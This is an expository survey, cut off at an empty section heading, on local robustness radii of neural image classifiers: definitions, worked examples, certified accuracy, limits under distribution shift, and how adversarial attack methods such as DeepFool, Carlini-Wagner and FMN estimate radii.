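# Local robustness radii in neural classifiers and their limits under distribution shift

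## Robustness radii and distribution shift defined

A robustness radius is the distance from an input to the nearest input that a classifier labels differently. For a neural network that classifies photographs, a photograph's radius is the size of the smallest change to its pixels that changes the network's answer. Interest in these distances grew out of work by Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that the change can be too small for a person to notice. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, credit them with the term "adversarial example", which means an input altered slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier mislabels it. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one. The usual remedy is adversarial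 training. At each step, the training program searches a small region around each training input for the change that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the altered input.

A robustness radius describes the area around a single input, while distribution shift is a difference between the population of inputs a network was trained on and the population it receives in use. Researchers disagree about how much can be learned from radii about performance after a shift, partly because they define their terms loosely.

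### Scores, margins and norms

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers such as pixel values, and computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$. Its prediction $\hat y(x)$ is the class with the highest score. The margin is the lead of that class over the runner-up:

$$m(x) = f_{\hat y(x)}(x) - \max_{k \neq \hat y(x)} f_k(x).$$

The margin is zero where two classes tie for the highest score. These points form the decision boundary, and crossing it changes the prediction.

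Multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. Distance between inputs does not depend on the scale of the scores, but measuring it requires choosing a norm, which is a rule for the size of a change $\delta$. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. A ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of one input, so its shape depends on the norm.

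*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calculates that an $\ell_2$ change of size 1.0 to an image could alter one pixel by 255 (its full range), 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. An $\ell_\infty$ limit lets every pixel change by up to the limit at once. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) used an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 20 on the same 0–255 scale.

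With a norm fixed, the robustness radius at $x$ is

$$\rho_p(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\|_p : \hat y(x+\delta) \neq \hat y(x)\}.$$

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) use this definition and name in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. Bastani and colleagues call the same quantity pointwise robustness, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang call it the maximal safe radius. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change is never larger than its $\ell_2$ norm, which is never larger than its $\ell_1$ norm. Therefore $\rho_\infty \le \rho_2 \le \rho_1$ at every input, and a radius quoted without its norm is close to meaningless.

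### A changed prediction and a wrong prediction

That formula does not use the true label, so the radius can be approximated on unlabelled data, as *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) points out. It also means that misclassified inputs have radii. If a network classifies a cat as a dog, a large radius around that picture means only that the mistake is stable. However, *RAT* (2025) found that misclassified inputs tend to have smaller radii than correctly classified ones across several architectures and datasets, and used the radius as a measure of confidence.

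The radius can also be defined as the distance to the nearest *wrong* prediction, which requires knowing the true labels. Under this definition, a misclassified input has radius zero. For a correctly classified input, the two definitions give the same radius as long as the true label is constant across the ball.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the literature by what each author compares with the prediction at the altered input: the original prediction, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the altered input. All three comparisons agree if the classifier is correct on the original input and the true label does not change nearby. Both assumptions are reasonable for an imperceptible change to a photograph, but they can fail elsewhere. The parity function, for example, reports whether a chosen set of bits contains an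 odd number of ones. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so, as Gourdeau and colleagues observe, even a perfect classifier for parity changes its prediction one flip away from every input. Judged against the altered input's true label, the same classifier never errs, so its distance to an error is infinite. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers the extreme case in which the ball of allowed changes covers the whole input space. Requiring an unchanged prediction then favours a classifier that always gives one answer, while requiring a correct prediction favours the true labelling.

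Conversely, an input can be far from a changed prediction but close to an error. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output "yes" only when every bit on a list equals one. Suppose the learned rule lists 20 bits and the true rule lists only 4 of them. On random inputs, it takes about 10 flips on average to change the learned rule's answer from "no" to "yes". But it takes only about 2 flips to make "yes" the correct answer, and the learned rule is then wrong because it still outputs "no".

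Whether the radius depends on the true label matters for shifted data, because each shifted input has its own true label. Cohen and colleagues follow the common practice of defining the radius without using the true label and treating correctness as a separate condition.

### The radius of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier the radius has an exact formula. With two classes, let $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$ be the score of the first class minus the score of the second, and take an input where $g(x) > 0$. A change $\delta$ reaches the boundary when $w \cdot \delta = -g(x)$. Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a certain size can achieve:

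$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

No change smaller than $g(x)/\|w\|_q$ can therefore reach the boundary, and a change of exactly that size does reach it if it points the right way. In $\ell_2$ the right way is straight against $w$. In $\ell_\infty$ every coordinate moves by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers $g$, and in $\ell_1$ the whole change goes into the coordinate with the largest weight. Hence

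$$\rho_p(x) = \frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_q},$$

the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, while $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are each other's. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove the formula geometrically in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, by growing a ball around the input until it touches the boundary. With weights $(3, 4)$ and a margin of 12, the radius is $12/7 \approx 1.71$ in $\ell_\infty$, $12/5 = 2.4$ in $\ell_2$ and $12/4 = 3$ in $\ell_1$.

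With more than two classes, one applies the formula to the predicted class and each other class in turn, using the difference between their weights, and keeps the smallest result, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) do in *DeepFool*. The smallest result may not come from the class with the second-highest score, because a class with a lower score can have a closer decision boundary if its weights differ more from those of the predicted class.

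### A small network with an exact radius

Most neural networks are not linear, but many are linear in pieces. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a network with two inputs and two such units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2), \quad g = h_1 - h_2 + 1.$$

The network predicts class A where $g > 0$ and class B elsewhere. The two units come from a worked example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang, but the output is simpler than theirs. At the input $(2, 1)$, the units give $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, so $g = 3$ and the network predicts A.

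Each unit is either on or off, which cuts the plane into four regions with a linear formula for $g$ in each.

| Region | Formula for $g$ | Where $g = 0$ | Distance from $(2,1)$ to that part of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units on: $x_1+x_2 \ge 0$, $x_1-x_2 \ge 0$ | $2x_2 + 1$ | $x_2 = -0.5$, with $x_1 \ge 0.5$ | 1.5 in $\ell_2$ and in $\ell_\infty$ |
| Only $h_1$ on: $x_1+x_2 \ge 0$, $x_1-x_2 < 0$ | $x_1 + x_2 + 1$ | nowhere, since $g \ge 1$ | none |
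| Only $h_2$ on: $x_1+x_2 < 0$, $x_1-x_2 \ge 0$ | $1 - x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2 = 1$, with $x_1 < 0.5$ | more than 2.12 in $\ell_2$, more than 1.5 in $\ell_\infty$ |
| Both units off: $x_1+x_2 < 0$, $x_1-x_2 < 0$ | $1$ | nowhere | none |

The input $(2, 1)$ lies in the region where both units are on. The weights there are $(0, 2)$, whose dual norm is 2 whichever norm is used, so the linear formula gives $3/2 = 1.5$. The formula applies because the nearest boundary point, $(2, -0.5)$, is also in this region. The only other piece of the boundary, where only $h_2$ is on, is farther away. The radius at $(2, 1)$ is therefore exactly 1.5 in both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$.

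The line $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ is a boundary only where $h_1$ is off. It passes through $(2, 1)$, which lies outside that region, so using it there would wrongly give a radius of zero.

Two units make four regions, and each further unit can double the count, so checking every region soon becomes infeasible. Bastani and colleagues searched only the region that contains the input. This happens to give the right radius for the small network, but in general a closer decision boundary may lie in a neighboring region, in which case the search overestimates the radius.

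### Bounds and certified accuracy

If an input at distance $d$ from the original receives a different label, the radius is at most $d$. On the small network, $(2, -1)$ has $g = -1$ and lies at distance 2, so the radius is at most 2. A lower bound requires a proof that no input within some distance changes the prediction, and failing to find such an input does not prove that none exists. Establishing the exact radius requires both a proof that the prediction stays the same up to some distance and an input at that distance, or just beyond it, that receives a different label.

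A certified radius is a proved lower bound on the robustness radius, so it depends on the proof method as well as the network. Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods from conservative ones, which may fail to certify a ball even when no input in it changes the prediction. A small certified radius may therefore mean that the decision boundary is near the input, or only that the proof method is weak.

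To summarise a test set, Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy at $r$, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least $r$. If a network labels 90 of 100 inputs correctly, and 60 of those 90 have certified radii of at least 0.5, its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 60 percent, whatever the radii of the ten misclassified inputs.

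The idea is a little older than the name. Wang and colleagues had defined astuteness, the probability that an input drawn from a distribution $D$ is both correctly labelled and far enough from the boundary:

$$\mathrm{Ast}_D(r) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\hat y(x) = y \ \text{and}\ \rho(x) \ge r\big].$$

Astuteness uses the true radius, which is rarely available. Certified accuracy replaces it with a proved lower bound, so it can only understate astuteness on the same inputs. Accuracy against a particular attack can overstate astuteness, since the attack may miss adversarial examples. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) treats the two figures as lower and upper bounds on the true value and tries to narrow the gap between them.

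Accuracy figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) also reports accuracy among certified inputs alone, in a task where a prediction within 10° counts as correct. All the methods it compares score near 100 percent on those inputs. Over the full test set, at a radius of 0.15 pixels, the proposed method scores 95 percent and two baselines score 39 and 2 percent.

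### Distribution shift

The subscript $D$ in the formula for astuteness indicates the distribution over which it is defined. A test set normally comes from the same distribution as the training data, and certified accuracy describes that distribution. Distribution shift means that the data encountered in use come from a different distribution $Q$, which may differ in the inputs or in how labels relate to them.

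Corruptions are the simplest shifts to produce. They are synthetic changes, such as noise, blur or fog, applied to existing images. Cohen and colleagues add random Gaussian noise to photographs and remark that, at moderately high noise levels, the distributions of noisy and natural images hardly overlap. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a network trained only on clean images to label the noisy ones correctly. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 194, far larger than the radii of 0.5 to 3 that Cohen and colleagues report for such images.

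A natural shift is a difference between two sets of unmodified real data. For example, a network might be trained on photographs from one camera and then classify photographs from another, with a different lens and different lighting. Bastani and colleagues list these changes among their reasons for wanting robust networks. The new photographs also show new scenes and are not altered copies of test images, so there is no obvious original to measure a distance from.

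A shift can also break a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in training but is otherwise unrelated to it. In a distribution that Gourdeau and colleagues built for a proof, inputs are strings of bits whose first two bits always agree, and the true label is the first bit. One classifier reads the first bit and another reads the second. Both are perfect on the training distribution, and both have a radius of exactly one flipped bit at every input. If the two bits then vary independently, the first classifier's accuracy stays at 100 percent and the second's drops to 50 percent, although their radii remain identical.

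On its own, a local guarantee covers only the balls that someone has checked, a limitation that Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) criticize in *Robustness of Neural Networks*. Requiring a minimum radius at every possible input would not solve this because, as Wang and colleagues note, only a classifier that always gives the same answer could meet the requirement. If every shifted input lies inside the certified ball of a correctly classified test input and has the same true label, the classifier is correct on all the shifted inputs. Real shifts seldom come with such an assurance, and arguments for a wider link between radii and accuracy under shift need further assumptions, for instance about how far the data points have to move from one distribution to the other. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) shows that inputs equally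 far from the boundary can have very different risks of crossing it, depending on how the boundary curves around them and the direction of the natural variation.

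## The case for measuring and proving local radii

The security argument for radii is that an attacker will look for the direction from an input to its nearest decision boundary, even though natural variation may never push the input that way. Test accuracy is an average over inputs chosen without regard to the network's weaknesses. If an attacker can alter an input by up to some distance, the network's security depends on how it classifies the worst input within that distance.

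### The nearest-error problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the attacker's search as an optimisation problem. Take an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a target label $l$ that differs from the network's prediction. The task is to find the smallest change $r$ that produces the target label and still leaves a valid image:

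$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat y(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The size of the smallest solution over all target labels is the $\ell_2$ robustness radius of $x$, restricted to valid images. Solving the problem exactly is hard, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for label $l$, and searched for a weight at which the resulting image received that label. This method would find the nearest image with that label if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the image it finds is close to $x$ but not necessarily the nearest.

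Even so, it found a very close adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network. One network with two hidden layers made no errors on its MNIST training images of handwritten digits, but adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) made it misclassify all of them. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5 percent. On images of 784 pixels, the adversarial changes have an average $\ell_2$ length of about 1.6, and the stronger noise about 8.4. Testing this network only with random noise would have greatly overestimated its radii.

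The attacker does not need access to the network. Szegedy and colleagues split the training images into two halves and trained a network on each. They then took adversarial examples for the first network and enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The second network misclassified 43 percent of the resulting images, compared with 2.7 percent of images altered by random noise of the same size.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggested one possible explanation for why fragile networks do well on ordinary tests. Adversarial examples may be extremely improbable and yet lie close to almost every test input, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number. In that case even a very large test set would rarely contain one.

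### Defences that later attacks broke

Many researchers tested their proposed defences by running the attacks known at the time. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Carlini and Wagner, examined defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one. Existing attacks had failed to find adversarial examples for distilled networks. The paper introduced new attacks that found them, and concluded that the defence had only limited value.

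*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied nine defences from that year's ICLR, a large machine learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust against an attacker with full access to the network, but without proof. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. Seven of the nine defences relied on spoiling this gradient. Some added a preprocessing step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks that followed the gradient failed, so the networks looked robust even though the adversarial examples still existed.

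Fairly simple changes to the attacks got round these obstacles. When a preprocessing step returned roughly the image it received, Athalye and colleagues ran the step as usual but left it out when computing the gradient. When a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while keeping their changes to the images within the size limits that the defences' inventors had set. Without the adversarial training that some inventors had added, none of the six kept more than 9 percent accuracy under attack, and the partly broken one kept 55 percent.

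The original tests could have caught some of these failures. An attack that can change the input by any amount should always succeed, so if it fails, it is too weak to test robustness.

Testing by attack does not always mislead. The nine defences included a version of adversarial training that kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted its inventors' claims. But they point out that one successful attack breaks a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A certified radius guarantees that no attack inside the ball can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The study left out two defences that came with proofs, so it is evidence against relying on attacks but does not test how useful proofs are.

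### A specification that does not define a cat

Radii also appeal to researchers in formal verification, who prove that a program meets a written specification. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe such a specification as a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then satisfy. An ideal specification for an image classifier would require the answer "cat" whenever the image shows a cat, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show cats. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, have the same problem when they try to define robustness over the whole input space. Their definition needs an oracle that gives the correct label for any possible input, or reports that the input has none, and no such oracle exists.

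Local robustness needs only an input $x$, a norm and a distance $r$:

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le r \;\Rightarrow\; \hat y(x') = \hat y(x).$$

This statement involves only numbers and network outputs, so a solver can try to prove it or find a counterexample. The only human judgement is the assumption that a small enough change to the input does not change its true label.

The assumption is easier to examine when the inputs are physical quantities. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, which are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict"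 and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A small range for each input describes a set of encounters that could happen in the air, whereas a camera would never produce most of the images in a ball around a photograph.

Developers of an earlier version had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests cannot rule out errors in a network with continuous inputs, because the network may give a wrong advisory at an input between two tested ones. Katz and colleagues instead proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They also proved that, for some individual inputs, small changes do not alter the advisory.

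The solver proved a property about distant and much slower aircraft on 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. For a related property, it found counterexamples in 35 networks. These were acceptable behaviour, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The fault was in the specification, which shows that it can be hard to write down what a network should do even when it has only five inputs.

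*DeepSafe* (2017) found inputs to one of the 45 networks that received a different advisory from the similar inputs around them. Experts on ACAS Xu confirmed that these were valid adversarial examples but regarded them as border cases of little importance. They could judge this because each example describes a particular encounter between aircraft. The right advisory has to change somewhere as two aircraft approach each other, so a small radius near that change need not be a defect.

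ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks. One property it covers is stability, which means that the output stays the same as the input varies over a specified domain. To prove stability, an assessor must first specify the domain, which can be a ball around a test input.

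### Radii across a whole dataset

Radii may also be worth measuring where nobody expects an attack, because they show by how much each input passes or fails at a given distance, while certified accuracy records only whether it passes. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimated $\ell_\infty$ radii for 12 networks trained on MNIST, using the first 100 training and first 100 test images and leaving out those that a network misclassified. For each image, they ran a complete verifier, which either proves a property or finds a counterexample if given enough time. By repeating this at different distances, they narrowed each radius to an interval of 0.002 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, except in 61 of about 2,300 cases, where time or memory ran out and left a wider interval.

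The distance at which robustness is tested can reverse a comparison between networks. At 0.012, a widely used distance, one network was robust on 100 percent of its correctly classified training images and another on 93 percent. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49 percent and the second on 66 percent. Someone who tested only at 0.012 would have picked the network that is less robust to larger changes.

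The radii of training and test images did not differ by a statistically significant amount, which suggests that a sample of radii describes new images from the same distribution. An image with a large radius on one network tended to have a large radius on another, but the average rank correlation on test images was only 0.39. The radius therefore depends heavily on the network as well as the image.

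Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin* (2025), reduce the distribution to one number. Despite its name, the robustness margin is a distance in input space and not a difference between scores. It is the distance $\epsilon_\sigma$ at which a fraction $\sigma$ of correctly classified inputs have smaller radii:

$$\Pr\big[\rho(x) < \epsilon_\sigma\big] = \sigma.$$

With $\sigma = 0.05$, 95 percent of correctly classified inputs keep their label under any change smaller than $\epsilon_\sigma$. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate instead of a distance. Kielhöfer and colleagues consider this choice easier for someone without training in verification.

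Two methods estimate the margin. The first sorts the measured radii and reads off a confidence interval. With 100 radii and $\sigma = 0.05$, the 95 percent interval runs from the second-smallest radius to the eleventh-smallest. The second fits a log-normal distribution to the radii, which assumes that their logarithms follow a bell curve. On three MNIST networks, the sorting method needed at least 200 radii to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, while the log-normal method needed about 100.

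The saving depends on the log-normal assumption, for which the evidence is modest. Bosman and colleagues could not reject it for 11 of their 12 networks, but with about 100 images per network, their test could easily miss a moderate departure. Liu and colleagues had earlier used lower bounds on the radii to test for a normal distribution instead, and could not reject that for 25 of 34 networks. A single number also loses information. The two networks whose ranking reverses between 0.012 and 0.04 were equally robust when Kielhöfer and colleagues compared them at $\sigma = 0.05$.

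Most of this evidence comes from small networks that classify digits. When Bosman and colleagues tested a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the verifier produced no conclusive result for 30 percent of the test images, and for more than half when the network was adversarially trained. They excluded that network from further analysis.

### Small radii as a sign of error

Since misclassified inputs tend to have smaller radii, a system could send inputs with small radii to a person for review. Liu and colleagues tested this with $\ell_\infty$ radii. On a network of about 100 neurons, an exact verifier took 11 seconds on average to check a single distance, which is too slow for live inputs. A faster method took less than a second and gave lower bounds between 44 and 100 percent of the exact radius, except for some that were zero.

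They then used the faster method on a larger MNIST network with 98.62 percent accuracy. Rejecting every image with a certified radius below 0.01 removed 75 percent of the misclassified images, at least 95 percent of the adversarial examples from each attack they tried, and 3 percent of the correctly classified images. Because this network makes few errors, the filter would reject nearly three correctly classified images for every misclassified one.

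The signal was weaker on a CIFAR-10 network with 74 percent accuracy. The average certified radius was 0.0017 for correctly classified images and 0.0009 for misclassified ones, but adversarial examples from a simple one-step attack also averaged about 0.0017. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the filter could search for adversarial examples with large radii. They expect such examples to be hard to find but did not search for any, so the filter has the same weakness against attackers as the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

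*RAT* estimates radii with quick attacks instead of proofs, and it adds a training method that enlarges the radii of correctly classified inputs and shrinks those of misclassified ones. One of its three measures is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For one network trained this way on CIFAR-10, the radius scored 0.959 and the network's own output probability 0.937. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the output probability did better, scoring 0.868 to the radius's 0.847. A radius is therefore not always a better guide to errors than the output probability, which takes almost no extra computation.

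Larger radii are not necessarily more informative either. In another experiment from the same paper, adversarial training raised the median radius of correctly classified inputs from 0.0009 to 0.0033, but it also roughly tripled the median radius of misclassified inputs. The radius distinguished the two groups about as well after adversarial training (0.825) as before it (0.829).

*RAT* includes one test under distribution shift, in which the method was tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images and then applied to corrupted ones. It detected errors better than the other confidence scores on all 15 types of corruption tested. Radii therefore helped identify which predictions on corrupted images were wrong, but the test does not establish whether networks with larger radii make fewer errors on such images.

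### Limits that proponents accept

Kwiatkowska and Zhang state that a radius of $\gamma$ protects the decision only against changes up to $\gamma$. Because certification takes a lot of computation, they recommend it for safety-critical and security-critical uses, and they expect safety assurance to require regulated processes and clear accountability as well. The choice of norm also limits the guarantee. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ changes gives only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways.

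Liu and colleagues also accept that local proofs cover only the balls that someone has checked. In their view, such proofs measure how robust a network is without proving it robust. They propose computing a radius for each new input as it arrives. Each new input then has its own ball, but the prediction that holds throughout that ball may be wrong. Bosman and colleagues generalise from measured radii to unseen images, but only to images from the same distribution.

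## Upper bounds from searching for the nearest misclassified input

Exact methods are too slow for large networks, so researchers usually estimate radii with attacks. The distance to any misclassified input that an attack finds is an upper bound on the radius, so a weak attack can overestimate the radius but never underestimate it. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance can therefore only improve the estimate.

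### The minimisation problem

Szegedy and colleagues posed the search separately for each target label. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, cover all the wrong labels at once, for a correctly classified image $x$ with label $y$:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x+\delta) < 0, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

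The first constraint requires some other class to outscore $y$. The distance is a convex function of $\delta$, but the set of inputs that satisfy the first constraint is generally not convex. A search that makes small improvements can therefore stop at a local minimum, a boundary point closer to $x$ than those around it but not the closest overall.

A search can settle on a boundary point that is not the nearest one, even in the two-unit network with $g = \mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2) + 1$. The network predicts class B at $(1, -1.5)$. The nearest boundary point is $(1, -0.5)$, at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1. The nearest point on another straight piece of the boundary is $(0.25, -0.75)$, at a distance of 1.06. The two pieces meet at a corner 1.12 away, so a search moving along the boundary from $(0.25, -0.75)$ would have to accept larger distances before it could reach $(1,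 -0.5)$.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier changes its prediction anywhere in a given ball. No known algorithm does this efficiently for every network. The proof uses networks built to encode logical formulas, so this worst-case result does not rule out good approximations on ordinary networks.

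### DeepFool

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the exact formula for linear classifiers again and again. With two classes and a score difference $g$, each round has three steps:

1. Compute $g$ and its gradient $\nabla g$ at the current point $x_i$. Together they define a linear approximation of $g$.
2. Move to the nearest point where this approximation equals zero:
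$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{g(x_i)}{\|\nabla g(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g(x_i).$$
3. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again from the new point.

With more than two classes, each round uses the multi-class version of the formula. At the end, the program lengthens the total change by 2 percent, because the rounds often converge to the boundary without crossing it.

For the two-unit network at $(2, 1)$, $g = 3$ and $\nabla g = (0, 2)$. The step is $-\tfrac{3}{4}(0,2) = (0,-1.5)$, which leads to $(2, -0.5)$, where $g = 0$. This single step gives the exact radius of 1.5 because the network is linear up to the nearest boundary point. The final lengthening turns this into an upper bound of 1.53. From $(1, -1.5)$, however, the search ends after the first step at $(0.25, -0.75)$, a distance of 1.06, while the true radius is 1.

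Curved boundaries cause a different error. Suppose an input is a single number $x$ and its score difference is $4 - x^2$. At $x = 1$, the nearest boundary is at 2, so the radius is 1. The linear approximation has slope $-2$ and reaches zero at 2.5. The label has changed there, so DeepFool stops and returns a distance of at least 1.5. In *SuperDeepFool* (2023), Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli measured this overshoot on a CIFAR-10 network and found that they could typically shrink DeepFool's changes by about a tenth before the original labels began to return.

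Shrinking the change DeepFool makes to an input does not correct its direction. The shortest $\ell_2$ path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, but each DeepFool step starts from the latest point, without accounting for the distance from the original input. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the total change and the perpendicular to the boundary. This cosine is 1 when the directions match, and it averaged 0.89 on a small network but only 0.14 on ResNet-18, a much deeper one.

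SuperDeepFool adds a correction after DeepFool crosses the boundary. It approximates the boundary there by a plane, finds the point on that plane nearest to the *original* input, and resumes the search from that point. On one CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the median distance from 0.15 to 0.10 but raised the average number of gradient computations from 14 to 32.

### Penalties, fixed radii and searches along the boundary

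The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaces the constraint on the label with a penalty, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. For a target class $t$ it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{k \neq t} f_k(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),\ 0\Big).$$

The penalty is zero once $t$ has the highest score. If the constant $c$ is too small, the search hardly moves from $x$, and if it is too large, the search changes the label as fast as possible and largely ignores distance. The attack therefore uses binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that works, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value tried. In one test on MNIST, this rule gave a distance within 5 percent of that for the best $c$ in 70 percent of cases, and within 30 percent in 98 percent of cases. The form of the penalty had a larger effect, with the best of seven candidates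 giving distances about a third as large as the worst. Running the attack for every target class and keeping the smallest distance gives an upper bound on the radius.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches inside a ball of fixed radius. It takes repeated steps that raise the loss and moves any point that leaves the ball back to the nearest point inside. A binary search over the radius can then estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If PGD finds an adversarial example, the program tries a smaller ball, and if it fails, a larger one. Unlike the complete verifier that Bosman and colleagues used in the same kind of search, PGD can miss an adversarial example, and one miss can send the search towards larger distances than necessary.

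Two later methods reduce the distance during a single run. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, which uses DeepFool's linear approximation. FAB finds the point on the approximate boundary nearest to the current point and the one nearest to the original input, then moves to a weighted average of the two. Whenever the label changes, it goes a tenth of the way back towards the original input and continues, so it follows the boundary closer to that input. It can also restart from random points near the input, which helps it escape local minima.

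FMN, the method of Pintor and colleagues, adjusts the radius of a ball while searching inside it. It sets the first radii with the linear formula, the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. It then shrinks the ball slightly when the current point is misclassified and enlarges it slightly when it is not. The adjustments get smaller over time, and the point settles near a place on the decision boundary where the distance from the original input is at a local minimum.

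### How far the methods disagree

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran these methods on two versions of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. One had ordinary training and the other adversarial training.

| Method | Median $\ell_2$ distance, ordinary training | Median $\ell_2$ distance, adversarial training | Gradient computations per image, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 1.36 | 23 |
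| Carlini–Wagner | 0.21 | 1.17 | 82,667 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 0.81 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.80 | 37 |

Since these are all upper bounds, the smallest figure in each column is the closest to the true median. DeepFool's figure for the ordinary network is more than three times the smallest in that column. The choice of method also affects comparisons between networks. Adversarial training multiplied the median by about 4 when measured with DeepFool and by about 9 when measured with SuperDeepFool.

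*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison, testing 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowing each 2,000 passes through the network per image. It recorded the smallest distance that any attack found for each image, then scored every attack by how closely it matched these distances over the whole range. A score of 100 means that the attack always found the smallest distance. In $\ell_2$ on five CIFAR-10 networks, the top score was 93, reached by both DDN, which FMN extends, and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. DeepFool scored 41 in one software library and 32 in another.

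APGD was designed for a fixed radius, but with a search over radii it competed with the methods built to minimise distance. Its score depended heavily on the implementation. In $\ell_1$ on CIFAR-10, the original implementation scored 91 and the ART library's version scored 26. The ART version made five random starts at each radius instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller radii. Two papers that name the same attack may therefore report quite different distances for the same network.

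No attack scored 100 in any norm, which is a reason to combine several attacks. But the scores are relative to the other attacks tested, so the benchmark cannot detect a closer adversarial example that all 102 implementations missed.

### Found distances compared with exact ones

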